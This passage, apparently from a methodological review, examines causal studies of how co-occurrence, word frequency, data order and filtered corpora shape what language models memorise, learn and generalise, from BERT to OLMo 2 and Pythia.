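The subject–object effect hardly depends on the seed, so an unlucky run of BERT does not explain it. Correct answers that happen to match the most frequent object do not explain it either, since Elazar and colleagues calculated that a model that always answered correctly would score only 0.23. They also tested models with random parameters, which had learned nothing from any corpus. The subject–object effects in these models were all within half a point of zero, but the pattern–object effects ranged from −3.52 to 3.58. The smallest pattern–object effect in the table,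 3.10, could therefore be an artefact of the method.

Elazar and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa on the same text as BERT, yet its subject–object effect was less than a third as large. The same co-occurrence counts can evidently have quite different effects under different training methods. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT and ALBERT show larger effects because they also learn a second task, about how sentences follow one another, which RoBERTa does not.

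They also saved RoBERTa after each of its 83 passes through the corpus. The subject–object effect settled after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for about 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.39. A model trained on most of its corpus only once or a few times might never show this rise.

The averages combine relations with very different effects. In the MultiBERTs, the subject–object effect was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers but 1.93 points for places of birth. The small birthplace effect fits poorly with the paper's opening example, in which a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often with his name.

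### How much the effects show

The 18.54 is a difference between two rates, like the 12 points between 28% and 16% in the invented table, so the paper is too loose when it describes the figure as the percentage of BERT-base's predictions that are "based on" co-occurrence. With a yes-or-no outcome, an average effect equals the share of cases that the treatment turns from no to yes, minus the share that it turns from yes to no. If the estimate is right, being the most frequent object therefore produces a match in at least 18.54% of the matched cases. But those cases include the anti-patterns, so the share among BERT's predictions on ordinary text could be quite different.

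The paper's printed formula for the effect also has the subtraction reversed, as E(Y | do(X=0)) − E(Y | do(X=1)). Under that formula, a model that always output the most frequent object would score −100. The paper gives its score as 100, so the calculations must have subtracted the untreated rate from the treated one.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models lack generalisation. The facts in their test come from Wikipedia, which the models were trained on, so the researchers argue that a model that relies on co-occurrence has failed to learn those facts properly. They grant that association is a good basis for guessing when a fact is missing from the corpus. For example, if the corpus doesn't state where Enrico Fermi was born, Rome is a good guess.

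This goes further than the evidence. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, a model may not have retained every fact it read, in which case guessing by association is as sensible as it was for Fermi. Many anti-patterns also have no correct answer. Apple never sold Safari, but the model had to choose from a fixed list of companies, and "Apple" would have been a reasonable guess. The error about Paris is more damaging, since any other country would have been correct. Even so, it shows that the model ignored the word "not", and the same model may complete the sentence without that word correctly because it knows the fact.

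"Generalisation" in this argument means finding the right object for a subject and a relation, however the sentence is worded. Elazar and colleagues' results are evidence that these models used a crude shortcut on familiar material. They are only weak evidence about how uneven coverage affects performance on unfamiliar inputs, because the study did not test new domains or combinations known to be absent from the corpus.

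### Confounders that nobody observed

Adjustment cannot remove bias from unmeasured confounders, and Elazar and colleagues call the assumption that there are none strong and untestable. One factor they did not measure is how plainly the corpus states the connection between two names. Suppose plain statements raise the match rate by 30 points and are present in 60% of treated cases but 20% of untreated ones. The resulting bias would be 30 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 12 points, enough to account for the entire adjusted effect in the invented table. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to account for the whole effect. Elazar and colleagues left that analysis to future work.

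Even the confounder they did measure may not be fully controlled for. They sorted the counts into five bands, with the top one covering everything above 1,000. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, so the formula treats the two pairs as equally frequent. By definition, the most frequent object has at least as high a count as its matched partner, so some of the estimated effect may come from having more sentences rather than from ranking first.

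Narrower bands would help, up to a point. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that each band must contain both treated and untreated cases to allow a comparison. Narrower bands are less likely to contain both.

The process that produces a corpus can also be a confounder. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) studies this using simple machines that generate random strings. The researchers either select corpora that happen to have some property or impose the property themselves, then train a model on each corpus. Selecting corpora also favours the machines more likely to produce that property, and the machine determines the test as well as the training data. Imposing the property avoids this problem. Nadkarni and colleagues later tested co-occurrence in a similar way, by editing documents and retraining.

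### The order of training data

In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than a researcher assign the treatment almost at random. Pretraining provides one because developers shuffle the corpus, so chance determines whether the model trains on a passage early or late. If the developers also save checkpoints, researchers can compare the model before and after it trained on the passage.

Lesci and colleagues used this in 2024 to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that same passage. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate it, since the model is getting better at predicting text in general. Comparing the passage with held-out text, which the model never trains on, is also risky, because the held-out text may be harder or easier to begin with. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, combines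 the two comparisons:

effect = [Y_after(trained) − Y_before(trained)] − [Y_after(held-out) − Y_before(held-out)]

Y is the average log-probability the model assigns to a group of passages. Suppose Y rises from −100 to −92 for passages in a training batch, and from −104 to −99 for held-out passages over the same period. The estimated effect of training on the batch is the difference between the two gains, 8 − 5 = 3. Comparing the groups only after training would give −92 − (−99) = 7, which includes the 4-point lead the trained passages had at the start.

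The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens, which is safe here because a checkpoint cannot depend on batches the model has not yet reached. The second, known as parallel trends, is that without the training, the model would have improved by the same amount on both groups, on average. Shuffling makes this plausible, but it could fail, for example if developers remove duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out text. The model may then keep improving on held-out passages because it is training on copies of them, which would make the estimate too low.

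Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models. They followed 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones through checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, mainly during the first pass through the corpus, which took 95,000 steps. The immediate effect of a passage was larger early in training, when the learning rate was high and each update changed the parameters more. The effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. Effects were larger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, retained no measurable effect.

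By the end of the first pass, many groups of passages no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers should place early in training any material they don't want a model to memorise. They attribute the pattern to high learning rates overwriting older information and the low rates at the end preserving it. They may well be right, but all the Pythia models share the same data order and the same type of learning-rate schedule. A passage's position and its learning rate therefore change together, so this design cannot separate their effects.

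An experiment that deliberately changed the training data supports the same conclusion. Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise to the model's input for some training texts, as a kind of watermark, and the noise added late in training was easier to detect in the model.

The developers of Pythia expected such a recency effect but at first did not find one. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, reports that later work with better methods confirmed their prediction. The effect was probably missed at first partly because of the measure used. Lesci and colleagues found that log-probability detected the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model, while the share of words predicted correctly mostly did not.

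Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that much memorisation happens very early in training, which seems at first to contradict the recency effect. They studied passages for which a finished Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. Some of these passages occur at most five times in the corpus. By around step 1,000 of 143,000, the 1-billion-parameter model already predicted these rare passages better than similar passages it never memorised.

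However, if the copies are spread evenly through training, a passage with five copies has only about a 3% chance of having appeared by step 1,000. Most of the early advantage must therefore have another cause. Perhaps these passages are easy to predict, or the model had already seen similar text. Difference-in-differences would subtract an advantage of this kind, so the two studies may not disagree.

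*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies three definitions of memorisation to the same training runs and gets contradictory answers about when strings are memorised and in what order.

Eichin and colleagues found that, for passages with more than five copies, updates from other training data tended to undo what the model had learned. This fits the fading that Lesci and colleagues measured and would explain why such passages need so many repetitions.

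### When one text affects another

All of these methods assume that treating one case does not change the outcome of another. König and colleagues point out that this assumption is doubtful within a single training run, because every passage changes the same parameters. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that, at some training steps, email addresses became extractable even though the model had not trained on them at that step. The model had learned and then forgotten some of these addresses, which became extractable again when later text shared short sequences of words with them.

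Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, so they had to check whether the experiments affected one another. They devised a test to use before the main run, in which they continued training an existing checkpoint with the experimental texts added. Interactions between the ten experiments were negligible. The test also found known dependencies between language benchmarks, which suggests it can detect interactions when they exist.

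Interference also limits what difference-in-differences can measure. If training on a passage makes the model better at predicting held-out text, the method subtracts that improvement along with the general trend. This helps isolate memorisation, but it removes the transfer to other text that a study of generalisation needs to measure. König and colleagues also warn that an average over many passages may not hold for any particular one.

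### A cutoff in the vocabulary

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses another natural experiment, which arises from how developers choose a model's tokens. A common method builds the vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, and stops at a preset size such as 32,000. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one token; otherwise it reads "he" and "llo". The stopping point is arbitrary, and strings just before and just after it are much alike. Comparing these strings is less misleading than comparing all those in the vocabulary with all those left out, because the ones in the vocabulary are more frequent.

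Regression discontinuity uses this similarity. The researchers fitted a line to the average log-probability of strings by their rank on the list, and measured the jump at the cutoff:

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ · W

W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for other strings, f is the smooth trend, and ψ is the effect of a string having its own token. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, the effect was 2.88 nats, which makes a string about 17 times more probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was around 1 nat, or 2.7 times. These are small models trained on English, and the estimate strictly applies only to strings near the cutoff.

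This result makes the frequency curves harder to interpret. A word that appears more often in the corpus gives the model more examples to learn from and is also more likely to get its own token. Some of the advantage of frequent words may therefore come from the tokeniser, and adding examples after the vocabulary is fixed would not reproduce that portion of the advantage.

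## Editing documents and retraining the model

Part of a frequent word's advantage may come from the tokeniser. To isolate the rest, a researcher can keep the vocabulary fixed, change how often the word appears in the corpus and retrain the model. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) did this in an early controlled experiment on English grammar, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested whether it gave singular subjects singular verbs. Every verb form in the test had its own token.

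### Verb frequency and agreement

The test hid the verb in a sentence and compared the scores BERT gave to its singular and plural forms, such as "adds" and "add" after "the section". Many of the sentences were grammatical nonsense, like "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", so that only the subject indicated the correct form. On these, BERT chose the wrong form 15.6% of the time if the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence, and 17.6% if they never had. On natural sentences, the error rates were 3.3% and 8.8%. A model that had only memorised which subjects go with which verbs would have guessed on the new pairs and got half of them wrong. BERT had instead learned something close to a rule, which it applied to new pairs almost as well as to old ones.

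Frequency still mattered. BERT got 62.5% of the nonsense sentences wrong when the wrong verb form was at least 16 times as common in the corpus as the right one, and 2.2% wrong when the right form was at least 16 times as common. But verb forms that are common relative to their rivals also tend to be common in absolute terms, so these counts alone cannot separate the effects of relative and absolute frequency.

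Wei and colleagues therefore removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back a controlled number. In one set of nine models, the singular and plural forms of each verb appeared equally often, between 1 and 10,000 times. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. In a second set, they held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. Adding examples of the varied form increased errors on the fixed one. The total amount of training data differed by less than 1% between models, which is too little to explain either trend.

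The two kinds of error seem to have different causes. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell from BERT's internal representation of a verb whether it was singular or plural. For rare verbs the classifiers often failed, which suggests that BERT had not learned which form was which. It seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to learn this. When one form of a verb was much more common than the other, the classifiers did no worse than usual, yet BERT still tended to output the common form. More examples of the rare form would help in both cases, and fewer examples of the common form would also help in the second.

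### Restarting from a checkpoint

Wei and colleagues trained a new model from scratch for every setting, which is practical for BERT but not for much larger models. Nadkarni and colleagues avoid most of this computation by repeating only a short stretch of training. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 because its developers have published the training data and the checkpoints saved during training. For facts, which they took from the database Wikidata, they used the following procedure.

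1. Choose test items that the model learned during one stretch of training. A fact such as "The capital city of France is Paris" counts if the model first got it right at the end of the stretch and kept getting it right until a much later checkpoint (step 10,000 for the smaller model and 30,000 for the larger).
2. Search the stretch for documents that match those items, for example all documents that name both France and Paris.
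3. Replace them with unrelated documents from the next stretch. In over 96% of cases the new document had exactly as many tokens as the old one.
4. Go back to the checkpoint at the start of the stretch and train on the edited documents. The learning rate, the order of the remaining documents and the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its updates) all stay the same.
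5. Train again from the same checkpoint on the original documents, and compare the two models on the chosen items.

Nadkarni and colleagues edited two short stretches of training for each model. Each stretch lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, and they repeated every run five times.

Replacing the documents that contained co-occurrences, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of a stretch, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts at both sizes and in every stretch. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that named either the subject or the object suppressed learning completely, but this edit was far larger, covering 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents and 28% to 53% of the tokens.

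The reverse experiment used facts that the model would normally learn in the next stretch of training. It moved the documents containing their co-occurrences earlier, into the current stretch. Accuracy on these facts rose well above both its original level and the baseline, but it did not reach 100%, although the original model learned all of them one stretch later.

Co-occurrence is therefore a cause of fact learning. This evidence is firmer than Elazar and colleagues' estimates from finished models, because the facts and questions stayed the same while the documents changed. The specific pair of names also seems to matter. When the researchers swapped in documents expressing the same relation between other entities, such as other countries and their capitals, accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated text. Accuracy on all the facts they had not targeted hardly changed.

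Accuracy stayed above the baseline even without co-occurrence in one stretch, so co-occurrence is not the only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may also draw on earlier stretches, or connect two names through a chain of documents. The first explanation seems more likely to me because the model had already trained for at least 1,500 steps and may have needed only a little more training to get many of these facts right.

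 The experiment therefore does not show that a model can learn a fact without ever having seen the two names together.

The timing also limits the result. All four stretches fall within the first 3,150 steps of training, when the models learned most of the facts they would learn, and the researchers measured accuracy as soon as each stretch ended. The effect of Speck and Shepard's much smaller edit was undetectable by the end of training, and some of the effects measured here may fade too. The experiment measures how documents affect when a model first learns a fact, and the finished model may know the fact either way.

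### Is it the facts or the amount of text?

The largest edit replaced half the text in a stretch, which might disturb newly learned facts whatever the text was about, since such facts are probably the easiest to lose. The untargeted facts are a poor check on this because the model had not just learned them. Removing the same amount of text at random would be a better check.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a study of whether facts carry over from one language to another. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, editing the Persian text differently for each run. They then tested 500 facts in Persian, offering four wrong answers close to the right one. The English model scored 26.0% on this test before the Persian training.

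| Edit to the Persian text | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Remove sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Remove all sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Replace sentences naming the subject with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Remove random sentences that name no subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Random removal made no real difference, so the loss of text does not explain why accuracy fell to 32.4%. As with OLMo 2, removing co-occurrences lowered accuracy somewhat, and removing every mention of the subject lowered it much more. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model can still learn a fact when its two names are in different sentences of the same document, and removing co-occurrences left those sentences in place. Putting the names back in neutral sentences did not help and seems to have lowered accuracy,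 perhaps because the sentences were repetitive.

The third row is also evidence about generalisation. That model was trained on English text about the subjects and on Persian text that never mentioned them. In Persian, it correctly answered 39.9% of questions about facts it had learned in English and 24.4% of questions about facts it had not. The English-only model scored 27.5% and 24.1%, so some knowledge carried over, though most did not. Accuracy stayed close to the 26% floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English corpus, and reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. This last comparison is between different subjects, so it has the usual confounders. The model is also small, and English and Persian share no script, which may make transfer unusually hard.

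### Removing names from the whole corpus

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, hid the names in an entire corpus. A program replaced each person, place, organisation or other named thing with a placeholder such as PERSON184, and used the same placeholder whenever the name recurred in a document. It left dates and numbers unchanged. The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the original text and the other on the anonymised text. In their longest runs, on 20 billion tokens, anonymising the text lowered accuracy on two sets of factual questions from 33.8% to 3.7% and from 27.5% to 1.9%.

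The test itself causes part of this collapse, because the same program normally anonymises the questions, and a question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered. In one check that kept the real names in the questions, Cohen and colleagues list an average score of 2.9%, the same as with placeholders. It is a little odd that the two figures match to the decimal place, but one would expect a very low score from a model that has hardly ever seen the names, since the program missed only 10% to 13% of them.

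The researchers also varied the share of names they hid for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on the factual questions was 34.1% with no names hidden, 20.9% with half hidden, 9.0% with three quarters hidden and 2.9% with all hidden. If the program chose which mentions to hide independently, hiding half would leave about a quarter of the pairs of names intact, and hiding three quarters would leave about a sixteenth. Accuracy fell by 13 points with the first fourfold cut and by 12 with the second, which is roughly the constant loss expected from a log-linear frequency curve. This is a crude calculation from a few points, but unlike the original curves, it is based on a deliberate change to the corpus.

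When the test supplied a passage containing the answer, the anonymised models did better than their partners. In the longest runs, they scored 56.7% against 49.8% on a standard reading test. Evidently, models could still find an answer in a text after losing factual knowledge. It is less certain that they became better at it, because the anonymised model read placeholders while its partner read real names, and placeholders may make the possible answers easier to spot. With real names restored, the anonymised model's score on a fact-checking test dropped from 93.8% to 89.6%, while its average on three commonsense tests barely changed.

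Hiding names late in training had a much weaker effect. When Cohen and colleagues continued training a model on anonymised text after it had trained on ordinary text, its accuracy on the factual questions fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. This supports the idea that OLMo 2 kept many facts after the edits because of documents it had trained on earlier.

### Pronouns and exam questions

Nadkarni and colleagues also applied their recipe to gender bias, where an edit can be as small as a pronoun. The model's task is to identify which person the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype for a profession and sentences that go against it. They chose professions for which the model was right only when the sentence fitted the stereotype. They then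 changed all pronouns of the stereotyped gender to the other gender in every document that mentioned one of these professions.

The edit changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but under 1% of the tokens. Bias fell in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions, and fell more in the smaller model, which had been more biased. Pythia's developers had earlier swapped pronouns and found a similar result. Since nearly all the text stayed the same, a change of topic or style cannot explain the effect. However, the samples were small, at 18 to 91 sentence pairs. The edit also changed pronouns that referred to someone other than the developer or designer, so it is unclear which pronouns mattered.

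Exam questions are harder to match with documents because many contain no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used two other search methods. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving more weight to rare words. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning. For each question the model had just learned, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. The table gives accuracy (%) on those questions, averaged over three runs. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the other two tests are about science.

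| Test and model size | Original documents | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the 25% to 28% that a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. Adding matching documents usually raised accuracy. On MMLU questions that the larger model had not yet learned, adding documents matched by BM25 raised it from 13.6% to 53.7%.

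The matching was imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate a sample of the matched documents, including those for the Wikidata facts. Depending on the test and the search method, it rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as containing enough information to answer the question. One of the researchers rated a smaller sample, and these ratings agreed only moderately with GPT-5's. Many of the replaced documents were therefore irrelevant, and an unknown number of relevant ones stayed in the training data. BM25 found more relevant documents than DPR, and replacing the documents it found had larger effects, which is consistent with the relevant documents causing those effects.

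The first column of the table shows how much identical runs can differ. The researchers chose questions that the model had answered correctly at the end of the stretch, so an exact repeat would score 100%. The repeats scored between 78.0% and 89.8%. Comparing the edited run with the original checkpoint would therefore overstate the effect of editing. For the larger model on MMLU, that comparison gives a drop of 53 points, while comparing with the repeated runs gives 38. The smallest effect in the table, 3.8 points for DPR on MMLU, may be noise, because it is not much larger than the standard deviation of 2.8 points between the edited runs.

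### Many experiments in one training run

Restarting from a checkpoint takes little compute, but it cannot show what an edit does over a whole training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments within a single full run, so that the experiments shared its compute. Their main model has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight processors. It started from the same random parameters as an ordinary OLMo 2 model and trained on the same documents in the same order, apart from the 1.8% that they changed. The ordinary model is the comparison for all ten experiments.

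One experiment replaced 0.09% of the corpus with artificial arithmetic word problems that took at most ten steps to solve. The model trained on this corpus answered 51.5% of new five-step problems correctly, against 5.8% for the ordinary model. It generalised only slightly to eleven-step problems, which were longer than any in the added text. It answered 7.2% of these correctly, against 4.6% for the ordinary model and 4.3% for guessing.

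Another experiment measured how much text a model needs to learn a fact. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm checked the probability the model assigned to certain statements about invented people and places, then raised or lowered the number of paraphrases of four short texts in the next part of the corpus. The paraphrases made up 0.012% of the corpus, and by the end the model answered 25% of questions about these people and places correctly.

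Five of the experiments repeated published work, including studies of memorisation and of hidden triggers planted in training data, and all five reproduced the main findings. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the ordinary model could recite. The model trained without those copies still completed 74.4% of the passages word for word. Many were software licences and other standard text, so close variants presumably remained in the corpus, just as other evidence remained after co-occurrences were removed.

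All this is valid only if the experiments do not interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if, for each experiment i and every set T of the others,

Y_i({i}) has the same distribution as Y_i({i} ∪ T)

Here Y_i is the outcome of experiment i, and the brackets list the experiments present in the run. Adding other experiments to the run must not change that outcome, except by chance. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, which would defeat the purpose of combining them in one run.

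Their less compute-intensive test, described earlier, continues training from an existing checkpoint. Each trial lasts 100 steps, with text from a single experiment replacing about 1% of the data, and a final trial adds all the texts at once. To measure how much the scores drift on their own, they also train for 2,000 steps with no edits. The dependencies between standard benchmarks could be large. For example, training on the answers to one science test raised the score on a harder version by 6.2 points. Interactions between their own experiments remained negligible in models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

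The combined edits also had little effect on the model's overall performance. The edited model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions that were not part of any experiment, compared with 55.51% for the ordinary model.

The test could miss interference that builds up slowly over a full run, or that needs a particular combination of three or four experiments. It also doesn't work for an experiment that requires text to be absent throughout training, such as the one with the 1,000 passages, because any checkpoint has already trained on that text. Sharing a run doesn't reduce the effect of chance either, since each of the ten results still comes from a single run.

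This saving is lost when an experiment changes a large part of the corpus, as removing every document that named an entity did, because such a change could affect the outcomes of all the other experiments. In the short tests, overall performance began to suffer slightly when an edit reached 5% of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. Several experiments on uneven coverage would therefore be hard to combine, since each is meant to change how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

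## Removing a grammatical construction from the corpus

In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete every sentence that contains a particular grammatical construction and train a model from scratch on the rest. They then test the model on the missing construction and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus. Grammar suits this design because even small models learn a good deal of it, and researchers can afford to train many small models.

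The phrase "a beautiful five days" in "We spent a beautiful five days in Texas" is unusual because English normally puts the number before the adjective and does not allow "a" before a plural noun. A filter for this construction deletes that sentence but keeps "We stayed for a few days", where "a" also precedes a plural noun, and "Six months is a long time", where a plural amount takes a singular verb. Sentences like these, which are related to the construction but do not contain it, are indirect evidence. If a model trained on the filtered corpus still accepts "a beautiful five days", it has probably generalised from them, unless the filter missed some examples. The words are still common in the corpus, so this tests generalisation to a new combination of known elements, not to a new domain.

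### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) ran this experiment with models of 97 million parameters. Their corpus, BabyLM, has 100 million words of speech, subtitles, books and simple articles, roughly as much language as a person hears while growing up. The construction appeared in 2,448 sentences, about 0.02% of the total. They removed these sentences, repeated other text to keep the number of tokens the same, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

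The test has 2,027 phrases that people rated as clearly acceptable and that do not appear in the corpus. Each comes with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". The researchers scored each version C by

score(C) = (1/|C|) · log [ p_m(C | prefix) / p_u(C) ]

Here |C| is the length of the phrase, p_m is the probability the model gives it after the preceding words, and p_u is its probability based on word frequencies alone. Dividing by p_u keeps a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. The model's answer counts as correct only if the correct version scores higher than all four faulty ones.

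Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models that had never seen the construction got 47%, well above chance. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A fairer baseline is 20%, because a model that scored all five versions at random would rank the correct one first a fifth of the time.

Examples that the filter missed are unlikely to explain why models can still handle the construction after its removal, since the filter found 17 of 18 examples in a final hand check. The researchers also trained models on scrambled versions of the construction, such as "five beautiful a days", in place of the real one. These models got about 43% right on the real order, which had been filtered out of their training data, but only 37% on the scrambled order they were trained on. Something else in English evidently helps models learn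 the real construction.

To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed related material as well.

| Also removed | Example | Sentences or phrases affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern with other determiners | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar phrases | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| All plural amounts treated as singular, including the row above | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
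| Enough adjectives after "a" to make them as common there as numbers | "a beautiful day" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text, as much as in the row above | – | 571,874 | Small |

Removing the plural amounts made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. The random removal took out far more text but lowered the likelihood much less, so the amount of text removed does not explain the drop. Removing the related material had a much smaller effect when the 2,448 direct examples of the construction stayed in the corpus.

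Direct examples help, but a model can also learn something about a construction it has never seen. The frequency curves for images and facts cannot predict this, because they use only the logarithm of a concept's own count, which is undefined at zero. Here, the relevant count includes tens of thousands of sentences containing related phrases, such as "a few days". Without any examples of "a beautiful five days", a model trained on few of these related phrases would have learned the construction less well than one trained on many.

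The variety of the examples matters as well as their number. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 sentences in half by how varied the words in the construction were. Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new examples of the construction than those trained on the repetitive half, except when the split was based only on the variety of the numerals.

### Could local word patterns explain it?

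The models might have learned only which words tend to appear next to each other. In BabyLM, "a" precedes an adjective about 14.6 times as often as it precedes a number, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". As the table shows, this pattern does contribute.

To check whether the larger models were repeating particular strings, the researchers trained n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences. Models using sequences of two and four words got 0% of the test right, which rules out that explanation. The larger models could still be using local patterns over types of words, because a neural network can learn that adjectives in general follow "a", whereas an n-gram model treats "beautiful" and "lovely" as unrelated. Much of the indirect evidence is local, since "a few days" is only three words long. Even so, a model that extends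 a local pattern to a phrase it has never seen is generalising.

### Fifteen grammatical tests

Results for one rare phrase may not be typical. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to fifteen phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and the passive. They trained models on about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ slightly, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. Guessing would score 50%. The transformers trained on the full corpus had about 67 million parameters. On two of the tests, they scored 72.9% for agreement across a relative clause and 93.5% for agreement between a determiner and its noun.

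*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the direct evidence generally had modest effects, but some filters left the model an easier task than others. The determiner filter removed only sentences containing the nouns used in the test, so the training data still included phrases such as "those products", and the model only had to extend the rule to nouns such as "sketches".

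Patil and colleagues' results imply that useful indirect evidence exists but do not identify it. Dai and colleagues searched for it in the same corpus using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much each training sentence affects a model's output. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained the model from the same starting parameters.

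Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all fifteen phenomena and all five starting points, with an extra loss of 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points and a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test also did less harm. The influential sentences were only slightly closer to the test in vocabulary than random ones, but they met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate across the eleven phenomena where this could be compared. For example, one BLiMP pair tests whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" after a long subject containing a relative clause. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

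The largest losses need some caution because they were mostly on phenomena that the models had barely learned, including a type of question on which the full-corpus models scored 31%, well below guessing. Dai and colleagues also chose the sentences using pairs built from the same templates as the final test, so some of those sentences may support habits specific to the templates. The individual numbers are therefore less certain than the general finding that structure matters more than shared words.

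### Invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, got much less encouraging results by adding text instead of removing it. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, between 0 and 100 times, and trained a small masked language model on the result. The test was whether the model had learned a grammatical property of the new word, across seven phenomena. If "wug" is the invented word, the model might have to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The inserted sentences gave three levels of help:

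| Type of evidence | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | "wug has devoted herself" |
| Same structure, different words | "wug is painting herself" |
| Different structure and words | "wug judges her work" |

The models learned from direct evidence, which was the correct test sentence itself, so this success may be memorisation. The number of examples they needed varied by phenomenon. For some phenomena, they failed to learn even from repeated sentences with the same structure, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

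These findings do not contradict the filtering studies, because the tasks are different. A model trained on a filtered corpus has already learned that "days" is plural and "beautiful" is an adjective, and is tested on whether a new arrangement of such words is acceptable. It can draw on tens of thousands of related sentences. Oba and colleagues' models have already learned the arrangement, but must learn what kind of word "wug" is from at most 100 sentences, with no clue in its spelling. Wei and colleagues found that BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a verb form was singular or plural, so 100 indirect examples may be too few. Oba and colleagues' training corpus was also about a sixth the size of Misra and Mahowald's.

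Together, the two designs suggest that models cope better with a missing construction than with a missing word. A model can use the rest of the corpus to handle a new arrangement of familiar words, but it has little evidence connecting a word that hardly appears to anything else. This may partly explain why models struggle so much with rare names and species, although neither design tested that.

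### The poverty of the stimulus

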